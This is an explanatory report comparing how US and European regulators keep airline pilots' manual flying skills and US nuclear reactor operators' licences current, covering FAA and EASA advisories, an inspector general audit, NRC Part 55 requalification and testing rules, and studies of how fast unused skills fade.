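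Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General examined what the FAA had done about the problem (*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, 2016). Its auditors picked nine of 81 airlines at random and interviewed their managers, the FAA offices that supervised them and, at eight of the nine, their pilots. They also read 19 of the airlines' plans for initial simulator training.

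Senior FAA officials told the auditors that pilots use automated systems about 90% of the time, but said that no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. None of the nine set an amount of time for manual flying in its initial simulator programme. Only five of the 19 plans specifically mentioned monitoring.

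Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments. This limit resembles the FAA's own advice, but the airline's senior managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so the hand-flying it permitted almost never happened.

Checks did not necessarily fill the gap. A pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most candidates switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during a check, to reduce the chance of a mistake while being graded. The mandatory engine-out approach limits this, but candidates can use the autopilot for much of the rest of the check.

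Two of the nine airlines sampled discouraged hand-flying, but with so small a sample, the share among all 81 airlines could be anywhere from a few per cent to more than half. The audit gives stronger evidence about the FAA itself, because the auditors could establish directly that the agency had no method for finding out how often pilots flew by hand and had given its inspectors no guidance on judging whether pilots were doing it enough.

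The auditors asked the FAA for standards for judging whether pilots get enough training opportunities to keep up their manual skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to its 2013 training rule, which introduced the stall and upset exercises described earlier. The auditors left the matter open because the FAA had not explained how it knew those exercises were enough.

### What the advice asks airlines to do

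The FAA's first alert on the subject was the one-page *Manual Flight Operations* (SAFO 13002, 2013). A SAFO, or Safety Alert for Operators, recommends action but does not require it. The FAA reported that a recent analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, but it gave no figures. It encouraged airlines to include hand-flying in both training and ordinary flights, and suggested doing so when workload is low. It also warned that pilots in enlarged long-haul crews, like the relief pilots described earlier, may get little practice.

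Above 29,000 feet, where airliners cruise, air traffic control may separate aircraft by only 1,000 feet vertically, and airlines must use the autopilot to hold their height precisely. The FAA's alert therefore suggested hand-flying outside that airspace. A pilot who followed this advice exactly would get no practice in the conditions that the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle at 35,000 feet. Crews can safely practise for those conditions only in a simulator, although they can practise visual approaches like Asiana's on ordinary flights.

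Three months later EASA gave similar advice in bulletin 2013-05, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013). EASA encouraged airlines to emphasise manual flight in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. It also said each airline should describe in its manual when pilots may hand-fly, taking account of traffic, weather, workload and the crew's experience, and agree those conditions with its national authority.

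A more detailed American version began with *Recommendation 16-9* from the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee, an advisory committee of industry bodies. The committee wanted pilots to practise flying by hand beyond the first 1,000 feet after takeoff and the last 1,000 feet before landing. It also recommended that each airline first formally assess the risks of practising on ordinary flights.

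The FAA adopted most of the committee's recommendations in SAFO 17007, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). The alert encourages pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals at least periodically, and potentially a whole flight, when conditions permit. The captain should decide each time, after weighing weather, fatigue, traffic, the crew's experience and the state of the aircraft. The FAA left out the formal risk assessment that the committee recommended airlines do, and relied instead on the crew's judgement of threats on the day.

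SAFO 17007 is also specific about what "by hand" means. Airlines should let pilots practise with every approved combination of aids, including these:

- autopilot off, with automatic thrust and the flight director on;
- autopilot and automatic thrust off, with the flight director on;
- all three off;
- automatic thrust off, with the autopilot and flight director on.

For training, the FAA adds a fifth example, with only automatic thrust on. That is close to the set-up at San Francisco, where automatic thrust and one flight director were on and the autopilot was off. The FAA does not explain why it gives this example only for training, and both lists are illustrative. Separating the combinations matters because an airline that records only "autopilot off" would not know whether its pilots ever control the thrust by hand.

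The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The advisory committee had said it knew of no evidence for any particular quota. Without a quota, airlines have no agreed way to tell whether their pilots have practised enough, and inspectors have no number to enforce. But a badly chosen quota could lead pilots to hand-fly in poor conditions near the end of the month to meet it.

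In November 2022, the FAA followed the alerts with Advisory Circular 120-123, *Flightpath Management*, quoted earlier. It is much longer and connects manual flight with monitoring and managing automation. An airline can legally ignore all of this guidance if it meets the landing, training and checking rules.

### Should pilots practise with passengers on board?

In its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, revised in June 2025, EASA accepts that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to handle an aircraft. It refers airlines to the FAA's circular for detailed guidance. As EASA reads it, the circular suggests the possibility of "extensive manual flight during normal operations", but EASA believes that a careful assessment should first set the conditions under which pilots may practise on commercial flights.

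EASA's reading is plausible, since the FAA had already raised the possibility of hand-flying an entire flight in 2017. The two agencies agree on the problem and on most of the factors that make practice unwise. They differ mainly on who should decide, and when. The FAA warns airlines against general rules, such as a ban on hand-flying at night, and wants the captain to judge each case. EASA wants the airline to set out the conditions in writing beforehand. On this point, EASA is closer than the FAA to what the FAA's advisory committee recommended in 2016.

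The revision tightened only some of EASA's advice. EASA no longer advises airlines to agree their conditions with the national authority, though it still expects the two to work together. It continues to encourage practice on ordinary flights where feasible, and it decided that the safety concern did not justify a mandatory directive.

One reason for caution about hand-flying is workload. The pilot who is hand-flying has less attention for navigation, radio calls and the wider situation, and the other pilot must monitor more closely while taking on more of the remaining work. Hand-flying is also less precise than a good autopilot, which matters on narrow satellite-guided routes and in crowded airspace. The Asiana trainee was hand-flying a type of approach he had never made outside a simulator, with passengers on board. You could see his accident as a reason to give pilots more practice, or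 as a reason to be careful about letting them practise on passenger flights.

Practising hand flying carries some risk on every flight where a pilot does it, but helps only on the rare flight where the automation fails and the crew struggle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew faces a difficult takeover once in a million flights, and that regular practice cuts the chance of a fatal error during it from 10% to 5%. Practice then prevents one accident per 20 million flights. If pilots practise on one flight in five, they make four million practice flights in that time, and a single extra accident caused by practising would cancel the benefit.

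No airline could settle this from its own accident record. Air France was making about 350,000 flights a year when the BEA reported, and at that rate it would need 57 years to complete 20 million. Airlines have to use less serious events instead, and EASA advises them to monitor the number, size and pattern of deviations from normal flight precision and adjust their policies accordingly. Such data could show that hand-flown approaches are less stable than automatic ones, or that the difference shrinks with practice, but they would not directly show whether a pilot could cope after a sudden failure in cloud.

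Simulators avoid the risk to passengers, and instructors can use them to present failures that would be reckless to create in flight. But the BEA found that crews usually know roughly which failures to expect, so simulator sessions do not reproduce the shock of a real failure. The Asiana trainee's simulator practice had also been unlike the approach he met at San Francisco. It seems sensible to use ordinary flights for routine handling in easy conditions, sometimes with automatic thrust off as well, and simulators for stalls, high altitude and unreliable instruments. Most official advice, including EASA's, is compatible with that.

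### Have airlines followed the advice?

The FAA commissioned a survey that could have answered part of this question, but no results appear to be public. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, drew up a questionnaire on SAFO 17007 for a planned 324 respondents at airlines and charter companies. The questions covered whether company policy included each recommendation, how long any changes had taken, what data the company had used to judge their effect, and whether the company required automation in some phases of flight.

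Even a full set of answers would mostly have described policies. The airline that confined hand-flying to low-threat environments could truthfully have answered that it allowed hand-flying under set conditions, yet its pilots hardly ever flew by hand. To measure the effect of the advice, you would need to know how many minutes each pilot flew with the autopilot off, and how many with automatic thrust off as well, before and after the airline changed its policy.

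There is little evidence that airlines' policies on hand-flying have changed much. In 2013, EASA reported that policies varied widely across Europe, with some airlines requiring full automation except during takeoff and landing and others encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. The 2025 bulletin describes the range in almost the same words. EASA may have kept the passage without surveying airlines again, so this is weak evidence that nothing changed, but it gives no sign that airlines have converged on more hand-flying.

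While one part of the FAA was encouraging pilots to disconnect the automation, another was helping to build routes that work best with it connected. The US auditors counted more than 1,550 new flight procedures that rely on automated navigation, and found that seven of the ten busiest US airports had significantly increased their use of such procedures for arrivals between 2010 and 2013. The auditors expected opportunities for hand-flying to keep shrinking.

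Training has changed more visibly. US airlines had until 2019 to introduce the compulsory stall and upset exercises. Airbus announced in 2014 that pilots learning its A350 would spend their first simulator session flying manually, before they were introduced to the automation. Asiana added straight-in visual approaches to its syllabus, according to an NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. An airline can prove that each pilot completed these exercises, but the changes don't determine how much anyone flies by hand between simulator sessions.

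Airlines could find that out from the flight recorders they already have, which log when the autopilot and automatic thrust are engaged. An airline can match those records to the pilot at the controls, subject to its agreements with pilots about using such data. Two of the nine airlines in the 2016 audit had already done part of this by analysing their autopilot use. The FAA had not asked the other seven to do the same.

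## What must a reactor operator do to keep an active licence?

To keep an active licence, US reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. They must also complete their plant's requalification programme, which repeats in cycles of up to 24 months, and pass a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. Operators who work too few shifts must spend 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague before resuming their duties.

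These rules are in Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They also cover senior operators, who can direct other operators as well as work the controls. The newer Part 53 and proposals from 2026 treat some new reactor designs differently.

### From Three Mile Island to Part 55

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island station in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators took a rising water level as a sign that the system was too full and cut back the flow, and about half the core melted.

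The operators at Three Mile Island could work the controls, but they misunderstood what the plant was doing, so they overrode a machine that was responding correctly. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that their training had prepared them much better for normal running than for serious accidents. The simulator they had trained on could not reproduce the conditions they faced.

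According to the NRC's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994), Congress directed the NRC in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 to require simulator training, operating tests on simulators, and requalification examinations run by the NRC itself. The NRC rewrote Part 55 in 1987 to comply, and most of that version is still in force.

### Which shifts count

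An operator must renew his licence every six years. Under the eCFR, he needs a medical certificate, a record of competent work and proof that he has completed requalification, and the plant must still need him. Renewal does not require a minimum number of hours at the controls. NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, the agency's manual for its examiners, confirms that operators can renew inactive licences. A plant's list of licence holders can therefore include people who have kept up their training and tests but have not worked a shift as an operator for years.

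Unlike these people, operators who have met the quarterly minimum may start work today. Only complete shifts count towards the minimum. At plants that mix 8-hour and 12-hour shifts, an operator can combine the two if they add up to at least 56 hours. Overtime counts if the operator holds a qualifying position, but not if they stay on as an extra helper after handing over to the next crew. Simulator sessions do not count, because the operator must fill a position on the plant's shift crew.

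A plant owner may put more licensed people on shift than the plant's technical specifications (its binding operating limits) require. The NRC lets work in these extra positions count towards keeping a licence active only if the owner has described the duties in writing and explained how the holder is "meaningfully and fully engaged" in them. Without that condition, an owner could keep spare licences active by placing people in the control room without giving them any work.

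A senior operator must also work at least one complete shift a quarter in a supervisory position, and can work the rest of the required shifts in either role. One who works only at the controls stays active as an operator but not as a senior operator. Someone licensed on two comparable units at the same site can work all the required shifts on one and stay active on both.

Each quarter starts on a fixed date, unlike a pilot's rolling 90-day window. So an operator could work five 12-hour shifts on 1–5 January and five more on 26–30 June, and keep his licence active despite spending the 171 days in between away from the control room. He would still have returned for training during that gap, since a training cycle usually lasts about six weeks.

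### How many licensed people a plant needs

Section 50.54(m) of Title 10 sets the minimum number of licensed people on site. A plant with one reactor needs two senior operators and two operators on every shift while the reactor is operating, and one of each while it is shut down. Two operating reactors that share a control room need two senior operators and three operators in total.

The rule also requires a senior operator to be in the control room whenever a reactor is running, and another licensed person to be at the controls. During refuelling, a senior operator with no other duties must directly supervise any change to the core.

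Operators can easily meet the quarterly minimum by filling these fixed positions. A single-reactor plant on 12-hour shifts has four positions to fill twice a day, or 728 shifts in a 91-day quarter. If five crews of four people share them equally, each person works about 36 shifts, seven times the minimum. The minimum therefore matters mainly to licence holders with other jobs, such as instructors and managers. If everyone worked only the minimum, the 728 shifts could keep at most 145 people active.

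Unlike long-haul relief pilots, reactor operators have enough chances to stay current, because the law requires people in the control room even when automatic systems do most of the controlling.

### Returning after a lapse

An operator who misses the minimum must work 40 hours of shifts in the position he will return to, under the direction of someone with an active licence. The hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the required shift handovers. A representative of the plant owner then certifies that he has done this and that his qualifications are current and valid.

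The NRC's guidance fills in the details:

- He must do the work himself and not just watch, so each active operator may supervise only one returning colleague at a time.
- He can split the 40 hours into part-shifts, but should finish them within a reasonable time, such as 30 days.
- He must take over from an outgoing crew at least once and hand over to an incoming one at least once.
- The tour should cover all the readily accessible major areas that contain safety equipment and that operators routinely visit.

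The regulation does not require the operator to take a test at this point, whereas a lapsed pilot must satisfy a check pilot. The evidence that the operator can handle an emergency comes from his last operating test, which he may have taken many months earlier.

Some senior operators have licences limited to handling fuel, which plants do only occasionally. These operators generally can't keep their licences active, and the NRC does not expect them to. Each instead completes one supervised shift, ideally during refuelling, before returning to the work. If that is impractical, the plant owner can set up a programme of specific tasks that the operator carries out or walks through on site. The rules in effect replace continuous practice with a refresher just before the work. Research and test reactors have lighter requirements of four hours a quarter to stay active and six supervised hours to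 return.

### An operator who stands four shifts

Suppose an operator at a single-reactor plant moves to a planning job in January and stands only four 12-hour shifts, or 48 hours, by the end of March. If the plant uses only 12-hour shifts, he is one shift short. If it also uses 8-hour shifts, one of those would bring him to 56 hours and keep him active. The NRC would not count the eight hours he could add by staying two hours late after each shift to help the next crew.

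His licence becomes inactive on 1 April, even though he is up to date with his training and passed his operating test in November. If an operator on that night's shift falls ill, the plant cannot use him to fill the position and has to call in someone with an active licence.

He starts his return on 6 April. He works three 12-hour shifts and four hours of a fourth under the supervision of an active operator, tours the plant and takes part in the handovers. On 10 April the plant owner certifies him, and his licence is active until the end of June. To keep it active in later quarters, he needs to work the full number of shifts. He has had to work 40 supervised hours to make up for missing one 12-hour shift.

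### What requalification covers

Every licence holder, active or not, must complete a requalification programme that the plant owner develops and the NRC approves. Each programme can last up to 24 months, and the next must follow promptly. Operators must take the written examination during the programme, but consecutive examinations can be more than 24 months apart. In an NRC example, an operator who takes examinations on 18 August 2012 and 27 September 2014 complies with the rule.

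The eCFR lists 27 control manipulations and plant events for the programme to cover, where they apply to the plant's design. Operators must do 12 of them every year. They include:

- starting the reactor up and shutting it down;
- controlling the steam generators or feedwater by hand during startup and shutdown;
- changing power by 10% or more with the control rods in manual or by adjusting the recirculation flow;
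- adding or diluting boron, which absorbs neutrons, while the reactor is at power;
- dealing with a loss of coolant, coolant flow, feedwater or electrical power.

Operators must practise the other 15 every two years. These include a reactor trip, a break in a main steam line, control rods that will not move, and the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity (the balance of the chain reaction). Operators therefore practise ordinary manual control every year but need to practise taking over from a failed automatic system only every two years.

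Operators can use the simulator for anything on the list that they do not do at the plant, and it is the only sensible place to practise most of the accidents. A senior operator gets credit for directing others through a manipulation, even without touching the controls. But the NRC also expects plant owners to train and test senior operators at the controls, because their licences allow them to work there.

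### When a plant owner can replace the list

The NRC may approve a programme based on a systems approach to training in place of the required lectures, list of manipulations and standard evaluations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987) defines five elements of such a programme. The plant owner must analyse the job, derive learning objectives from that analysis, build the training around those objectives, test whether trainees have mastered them, and revise the training based on how people perform at work.

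Under this approach, how often operators practise manual feedwater control depends on the plant's own job analysis and not directly on the list. Operators with the same kind of licence can therefore get different amounts of manual practice, as can pilots at airlines that design their own training under an AQP. The 24-month limit, the written examination, the annual operating test and the record-keeping rules still apply.

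The fifth element makes the programme respond to mistakes. If crews at a plant repeatedly mishandle feedwater during startup, the owner has to consider whether the training is at fault, even if everyone passed the last test. A fixed list of manipulations would not change after such mistakes, but outsiders can easily check whether each operator has completed it.

The list also still determines what simulators must be able to do. A plant-referenced simulator copies one plant's control room and lets operators use that plant's procedures. Under § 55.46, it must reproduce every listed event that applies to the plant and respond to the operator's actions as the plant would.

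The plant owner must test the simulator throughout its life, correct any differences from the real plant, and keep test results for four years or until newer ones replace them. If applicants for a licence use the simulator to gain experience, its model of the core must match the plant's most recent fuel load. The NRC can also approve other devices, or the plant itself, for operating tests. When a crew rehearses an emergency at the real control panel, they talk through their actions and do not have to operate the controls.

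### How an operating test runs

The operating test consists of a walkthrough of individual tasks and a set of simulated events. Plant owners normally run the test themselves. The NRC's inspection procedure, *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), describes what inspectors expect to find.

In the walkthrough, each operator performs at least five tasks one-on-one with an evaluator. Two are in the control room or simulator, two are in the plant, and the fifth can be in any of these places or be an administrative task. In at least two of the five, the usual method does not work and the operator has to find another route through the procedures, so operators cannot pass just by memorising the normal sequence.

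Each operator takes part in at least two simulated scenarios. A scenario should contain at least five malfunctions, a major disturbance to the plant and two critical tasks, which the crew must complete to keep the plant safe. Inspectors expect the test to be held at least once every calendar year. On that reading, an operator could be tested in early January one year and late December the next, almost two years apart, and still comply, although plants usually schedule tests about a year apart.

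The NRC's manual contains more exact standards for the tests the agency runs itself. An operator must complete four of the five walkthrough tasks correctly, including every critical step. Some tasks have a strict time limit, such as starting a backup feedwater pump by hand after all feedwater has failed. Each scenario lasts about 45 to 60 minutes. The pass mark for the written examination is 80%.

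Examiners also need an objective way to recognise failure. In one example from the manual, the operator must start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. With only that instruction, the operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still pass, so the examiners have to set the lowest acceptable pressure before the test begins.

The test mostly covers what operators have recently studied. When the NRC runs the test, at least 80% of the outline reflects the latest requalification training. Examiners make sure that about a fifth of the walkthrough tasks come from outside that training, because operators should always be able to perform those tasks. These tasks give better evidence of what operators remember without a recent reminder.

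### Grading crews and individuals

In the simulator, NRC examiners mainly grade the crew as a team, judging whether it completes the critical tasks and how well its members communicate and work together. No individual has to perform a set number of critical tasks. An operator passes the simulator part if the crew does well and the examiners see no serious mistake by that operator.

When an operator makes a serious mistake, the examiners ask follow-up questions to find out whether it came from a gap in knowledge or ability. If the questions don't settle this, they can run another scenario. An operator can pass the operating test only if their crew also passes.

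Grading crews makes sense because operators work in teams, and at Three Mile Island the whole control room crew failed to understand what was happening. But a weak operator in a strong crew can get through a scenario while doing very little. The five walkthrough tasks may then be the best evidence of what he can do alone. Plant owners must also evaluate each individual under their own programmes, so the amount of evidence varies between plants.

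### What happens after a failure

If an operator fails a test, the plant owner should remove the operator from licensed duties and provide retraining and a new test before the operator returns. This applies even to a senior operator who works only at the controls and failed only on supervisory duties. The new test must match the part the operator failed, and it may not repeat any item exactly. A second written examination needs at least 30 questions. A walkthrough task may be reused only if its conditions change enough that the operator has to do something different.

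If an operator fails a test run by the NRC, the agency normally tests him again on his weak areas about six months later. If he fails again, he takes a comprehensive examination about six months after that. If he fails a third time, he can lose his licence, and the NRC will refuse any pending renewal application.

### Why the NRC stopped testing every operator

From 1987, each operator had to pass an NRC-run examination and operating test once during the six-year licence, in addition to the plant owner's own tests. The NRC dropped this requirement in 1994, arguing that its examiners were largely repeating work that plant owners already did well. Unsatisfactory ratings had fallen from 10 of the first 79 evaluations of plants' programmes to 6 of the next 120.

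The agency also thought it should focus on plants' training programmes rather than on individual operators, because weak training was usually the cause when operators performed badly. Two-thirds of the unsatisfactory programmes had significant problems with emergency procedures. Some plants had not trained operators on difficult simulator scenarios, or had not retrained them after changing the procedures. Inspectors who examined the programme could find such faults earlier than examiners who came when individual licences were due for renewal.

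The old system could disrupt teamwork. According to one industry respondent, plant owners commonly rearranged crews for the NRC's test to group people whose licences were about to expire, so the NRC examined crews that did not normally run the plant together.

Of the 42 responses to the proposal, 36 supported this change. The main objections came from two states with nuclear plants. Vermont argued that the NRC had found the unsatisfactory programme at the Vermont Yankee plant only because it tested operators itself. Illinois argued that independent tests gave owners a reason to keep standards high, and proposed combining regular inspections with a test of all operators every six years.

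The NRC replied that inspections would also have found Vermont Yankee's problems, and would have revealed wider faults in the plant's programme. It could not prove this, but it had some evidence from trial examinations in 1991, in which NRC examiners and the plants' evaluators graded the same crews independently and reached the same results. The trials showed that plant evaluators could grade strictly, but were weaker evidence of how they would grade with nobody from the NRC present, which was what worried Illinois.

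Another reason for the change was that the NRC expected to save about $1.45 million a year, and plant owners about $1.24 million combined. The NRC still examines people for their first licence, and it can run a requalification test itself when it has reason to.

### How the NRC inspects instead

At a typical site, inspectors watch operators four times a year in the real control room and four times in training or tests. They also collect the test results every year. Every two years, at least two inspectors carry out a fuller review, usually with a week on site. The NRC budgets an average of about 82 hours of inspection a year, roughly two working weeks for one person.

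During the fuller review, inspectors watch part of an operating test and compare their own judgements with those of the plant's evaluators. They also check the quality of the questions, tasks and scenarios, and whether operators tested later in the schedule could have learned the content in advance. They go through one complete crew's records of training, tests and shifts. If anyone has reactivated a licence since the last review, they check at least one reactivation. They look at the simulator's known faults and what the owner has done about them.

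If more than 20% of operators or crews fail, the NRC treats the result as a performance deficiency, though usually not a violation. A failure rate of 50% or more can lead to a broader inspection of the plant's training. The NRC can resume running the tests itself if it loses confidence in the owner, for example after someone has compromised an examination.

NRC's *Oversight Program* describes the review held every two years as a check on the last two elements of the systems approach, which are testing mastery and revising the training. The revised procedure that took effect in January 2025 puts more weight on revising the training. Inspectors now start with mistakes operators made in the real plant and ask how the owner changed the training in response. They must also look at cases where the owner decided no extra training was necessary.

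### Pilot and operator rules compared

To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must work enough time in the control room. Operators practise for emergencies separately, in the requalification programme. The pilot recency rule is instead based on how many times a pilot has repeated one manoeuvre.

| | US airline pilot (Part 121) | US reactor operator (Part 55) |
|---|---|---|
| What the qualification covers | An aircraft type | One named plant, while working for its owner |
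| Recency | Three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter |
| Can a simulator count towards recency? | Yes, for all three | No |
| Longest gap without losing recency | About 90 days since the last landing | Nearly six months since the last shift |
| Return after a lapse | Three takeoffs and landings, including an engine failure, judged by a check pilot | 40 supervised hours and a plant tour, certified by the plant owner, with no test |
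| Regular tests | For captains, a proficiency check every 12 months, plus another check or a simulator course every six | Operating test every calendar year, written examination in each programme of up to 24 months |
| Manual work named in the rules | Engine-out approach at each proficiency check, and several hand-flown exercises every two years | Manual feedwater and rod control every year |
| Practice with failed instruments or automation | Unreliable airspeed every two years | Failure of an automatic control system every two years |
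| Can an approved programme replace the standard list? | Yes, an AQP | Yes, a systems approach to training |
| Who runs the tests | Check pilots | The plant owner's evaluators, with NRC inspection |

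## How fast do unused skills fade, and do the tests detect it?

Unused skills fade over months, at rates that depend heavily on the task. In simulator experiments, airline pilots who seldom fly by hand can usually still hold a course and height, though less precisely than colleagues who practise more. They do much worse at tracking their position without a computer or working out which instrument has failed. Regular checks show whether pilots can handle an emergency they have rehearsed, but the same pilots often struggle when a similar emergency surprises them.

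### How much people forget on average

The most cited figures on skill decay come from a 1998 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Arthur and colleagues. Tatel (2023) reprints their results in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* and compares them with a much larger collection of his own.

Each study in these collections tested people at the end of training and again after a gap. Researchers then express the change as:

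change = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out people's scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of one standard deviation moves someone from the middle of the newly trained group to about its 16th percentile.

Arthur and colleagues pooled 178 results and found an average loss of 0.95 standard deviations. The loss did not grow steadily with time. It was 1.01 after gaps of one to seven days, 0.65 after 29 to 90 days, and 1.39 after 91 to 180 days. People do not regain a skill by going longer without practice, so the smaller loss at 29 to 90 days probably arose because the studies with different gaps also tested different tasks. Half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 21 from gaps of more than 90 days. These figures are therefore a poor basis for a rule about how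 many months a pilot or reactor operator can go without practice.

Tatel looked only at procedural skills, which he defines as learned actions that involve movement, and found 1,352 results in 457 sources. He estimated that for each month in which people seldom or never use a skill, their accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations and their speed by 0.06. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the version in a psychology journal, reports that people lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

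In Tatel's line for accuracy, the loss starts at 0.25 and grows by 0.08 a month. The table applies this line to the intervals in the aviation and nuclear rules.

| Months without practice | Rules with a similar interval | Predicted loss in standard deviations | Where a person from the middle of the trained group would end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pilots' landings, operators' shifts | 0.49 | 31st percentile |
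| 6 | Pilots' instrument recency | 0.73 | 23rd percentile |
| 12 | Captains' proficiency check, operators' annual test | 1.21 | 11th percentile |
| 24 | Pilots' stall and upset exercises, operators' requalification programme | 2.17 | 1st or 2nd percentile |

The studies followed people who had only just learned a skill, so these figures should not be read as predictions for a working captain, who has repeated hers for years. The last row is at the very edge of the data, because only 14 of the 493 gaps that Tatel found lasted more than a year. The studies also disagreed widely. For accuracy, after Tatel allowed for the length of the gap, more than 80% of the remaining variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The table does show that the predicted loss grows by the same amount every month, with no sudden change at three months or at 24.

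### Hand control lasts better than navigation and diagnosis

Some of those differences come from the kind of skill. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. They could still scan the instruments and move the controls well, but had become much worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong.

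In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether the same split appears in pilots who fly regularly but leave most of the work to automation. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, including 623 in the past year. Eleven at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off while still following the flight director, but only two ever practised with the flight director off as well.

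Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach with different amounts of automation. The researchers counted a deviation when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned height, or when the course needle moved all the way across its scale.

Manual control held up fairly well. On the arrival, pilots with neither autopilot nor flight director went off course on one of 48 assignments and off altitude on five. They had more trouble with speed, missing seven of 48 assignments on the arrival, compared with four when the autopilot was flying. During the busy missed approach, pilots failed to meet 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown set-ups but only two in the other.

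The researchers then switched off the flight management computer, which normally follows the programmed route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. The pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts. All 16 had learned this in training, but none had practised it recently, and only one finished without an error. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on the chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum height.

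The pilots also flew with faulty instruments while the system that would normally have identified the fault was disabled. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the others, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned height. When all the airspeed readings failed, as on Air France 447, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, which the Air France copilot failed to do, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning four or more times, and one did so 13 times.

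Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. The researchers suggest that pilots keep their skills if they closely follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't. This is plausible, but pilots who are easily distracted in the simulator might just perform worse there, regardless of their habits at work.

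The experiment had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so some of their weakness in diagnosis may not be lost skill. Three of the 16 said they had not had much training in puzzling instrument readings to begin with. The group was also small and made up of volunteers, and the copilot in the simulator was told not to help. Even so, the contrast with hand control is large. It matters for the rules because a landing count mostly gives practice in hand control, if it gives any, and these pilots had kept more of that skill than of the skills they needed to navigate and diagnose faults.

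### Recent practice matters more than total experience

But hand control can decay. For his doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots on a hard exercise. They had to fly an instrument approach in a crosswind on one engine, with the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight director all off, and then abandon it because they could not see the runway. He and three colleagues later turned the thesis into a journal article (2010).

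Pilots with more total hours did no better, but those who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their airspeed more steadily on the approach. The number of hand-flown approaches ranged from none to ten and averaged three. Its correlation with steady airspeed was 0.44 after Ebbatson allowed for total hours, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots on this measure. He compared recent practice with around 70 measures of performance and found correlations with 12, where chance alone would produce a few. All 12 showed smoother or more accurate flying among pilots with more practice, and the link with airspeed was one of the strongest.

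The crew at San Francisco lost track of their airspeed, so the finding is relevant to real accidents. It does not prove that practice caused the better flying, because pilots who enjoy hand-flying or are good at it may choose to do more.

Comparing fleets avoids part of this problem, because the roster determines how often a long-haul pilot lands. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 57 pilots from a large European airline: 27 long-haul captains on the Airbus A340 and 30 short-haul first officers on the smaller A320. The researchers picked pilots at random and the airline scheduled them for the experiment as part of their work, except for two volunteers who replaced sick colleagues. Each pilot flew the last 45 minutes of a simulated night flight. The researchers disabled the autopilot before the final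 approach, and the pilot had to land by hand without a flight director.

This airline's licensing standard allows a pilot to stray no more than one dot on the display from the correct course or glide path. Seven of the 27 captains and two of the 30 first officers exceeded that limit. With only nine failures, the difference could partly be luck. The difference in the size of their errors is much clearer, with the captains' typical deviation more than twice that of the first officers for both the course and the glide path.

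The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the past 30 days. If that was a normal month, they were making about ten landings every 90 days, over three times what the law requires. The first officers had averaged 16.6 in a month. The group's average was therefore well above the recency requirement, yet several of the pilots could not meet the licensing standard when the automation failed.

Haslbeck and colleagues chose groups at opposite extremes, so the captains were also 20 years older on average than the other group, had left flight school 20 years earlier and flew a much heavier aircraft. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) partly addressed this by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four equal groups: captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of how precisely they flew. Recent practice predicted precision better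 than time since flight school or total flight experience. Aircraft type still varied with fleet, but age and rank are much less likely to explain the gap in precision between fleets.

Some evidence points the other way. In *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes examined incident reports that pilots had sent to NASA about hand-flown approaches that became unstable before landing. He found no significant difference between pilots of traditional and advanced flight decks. But reporting is voluntary, so the reports are weak evidence of how often each group flies badly.

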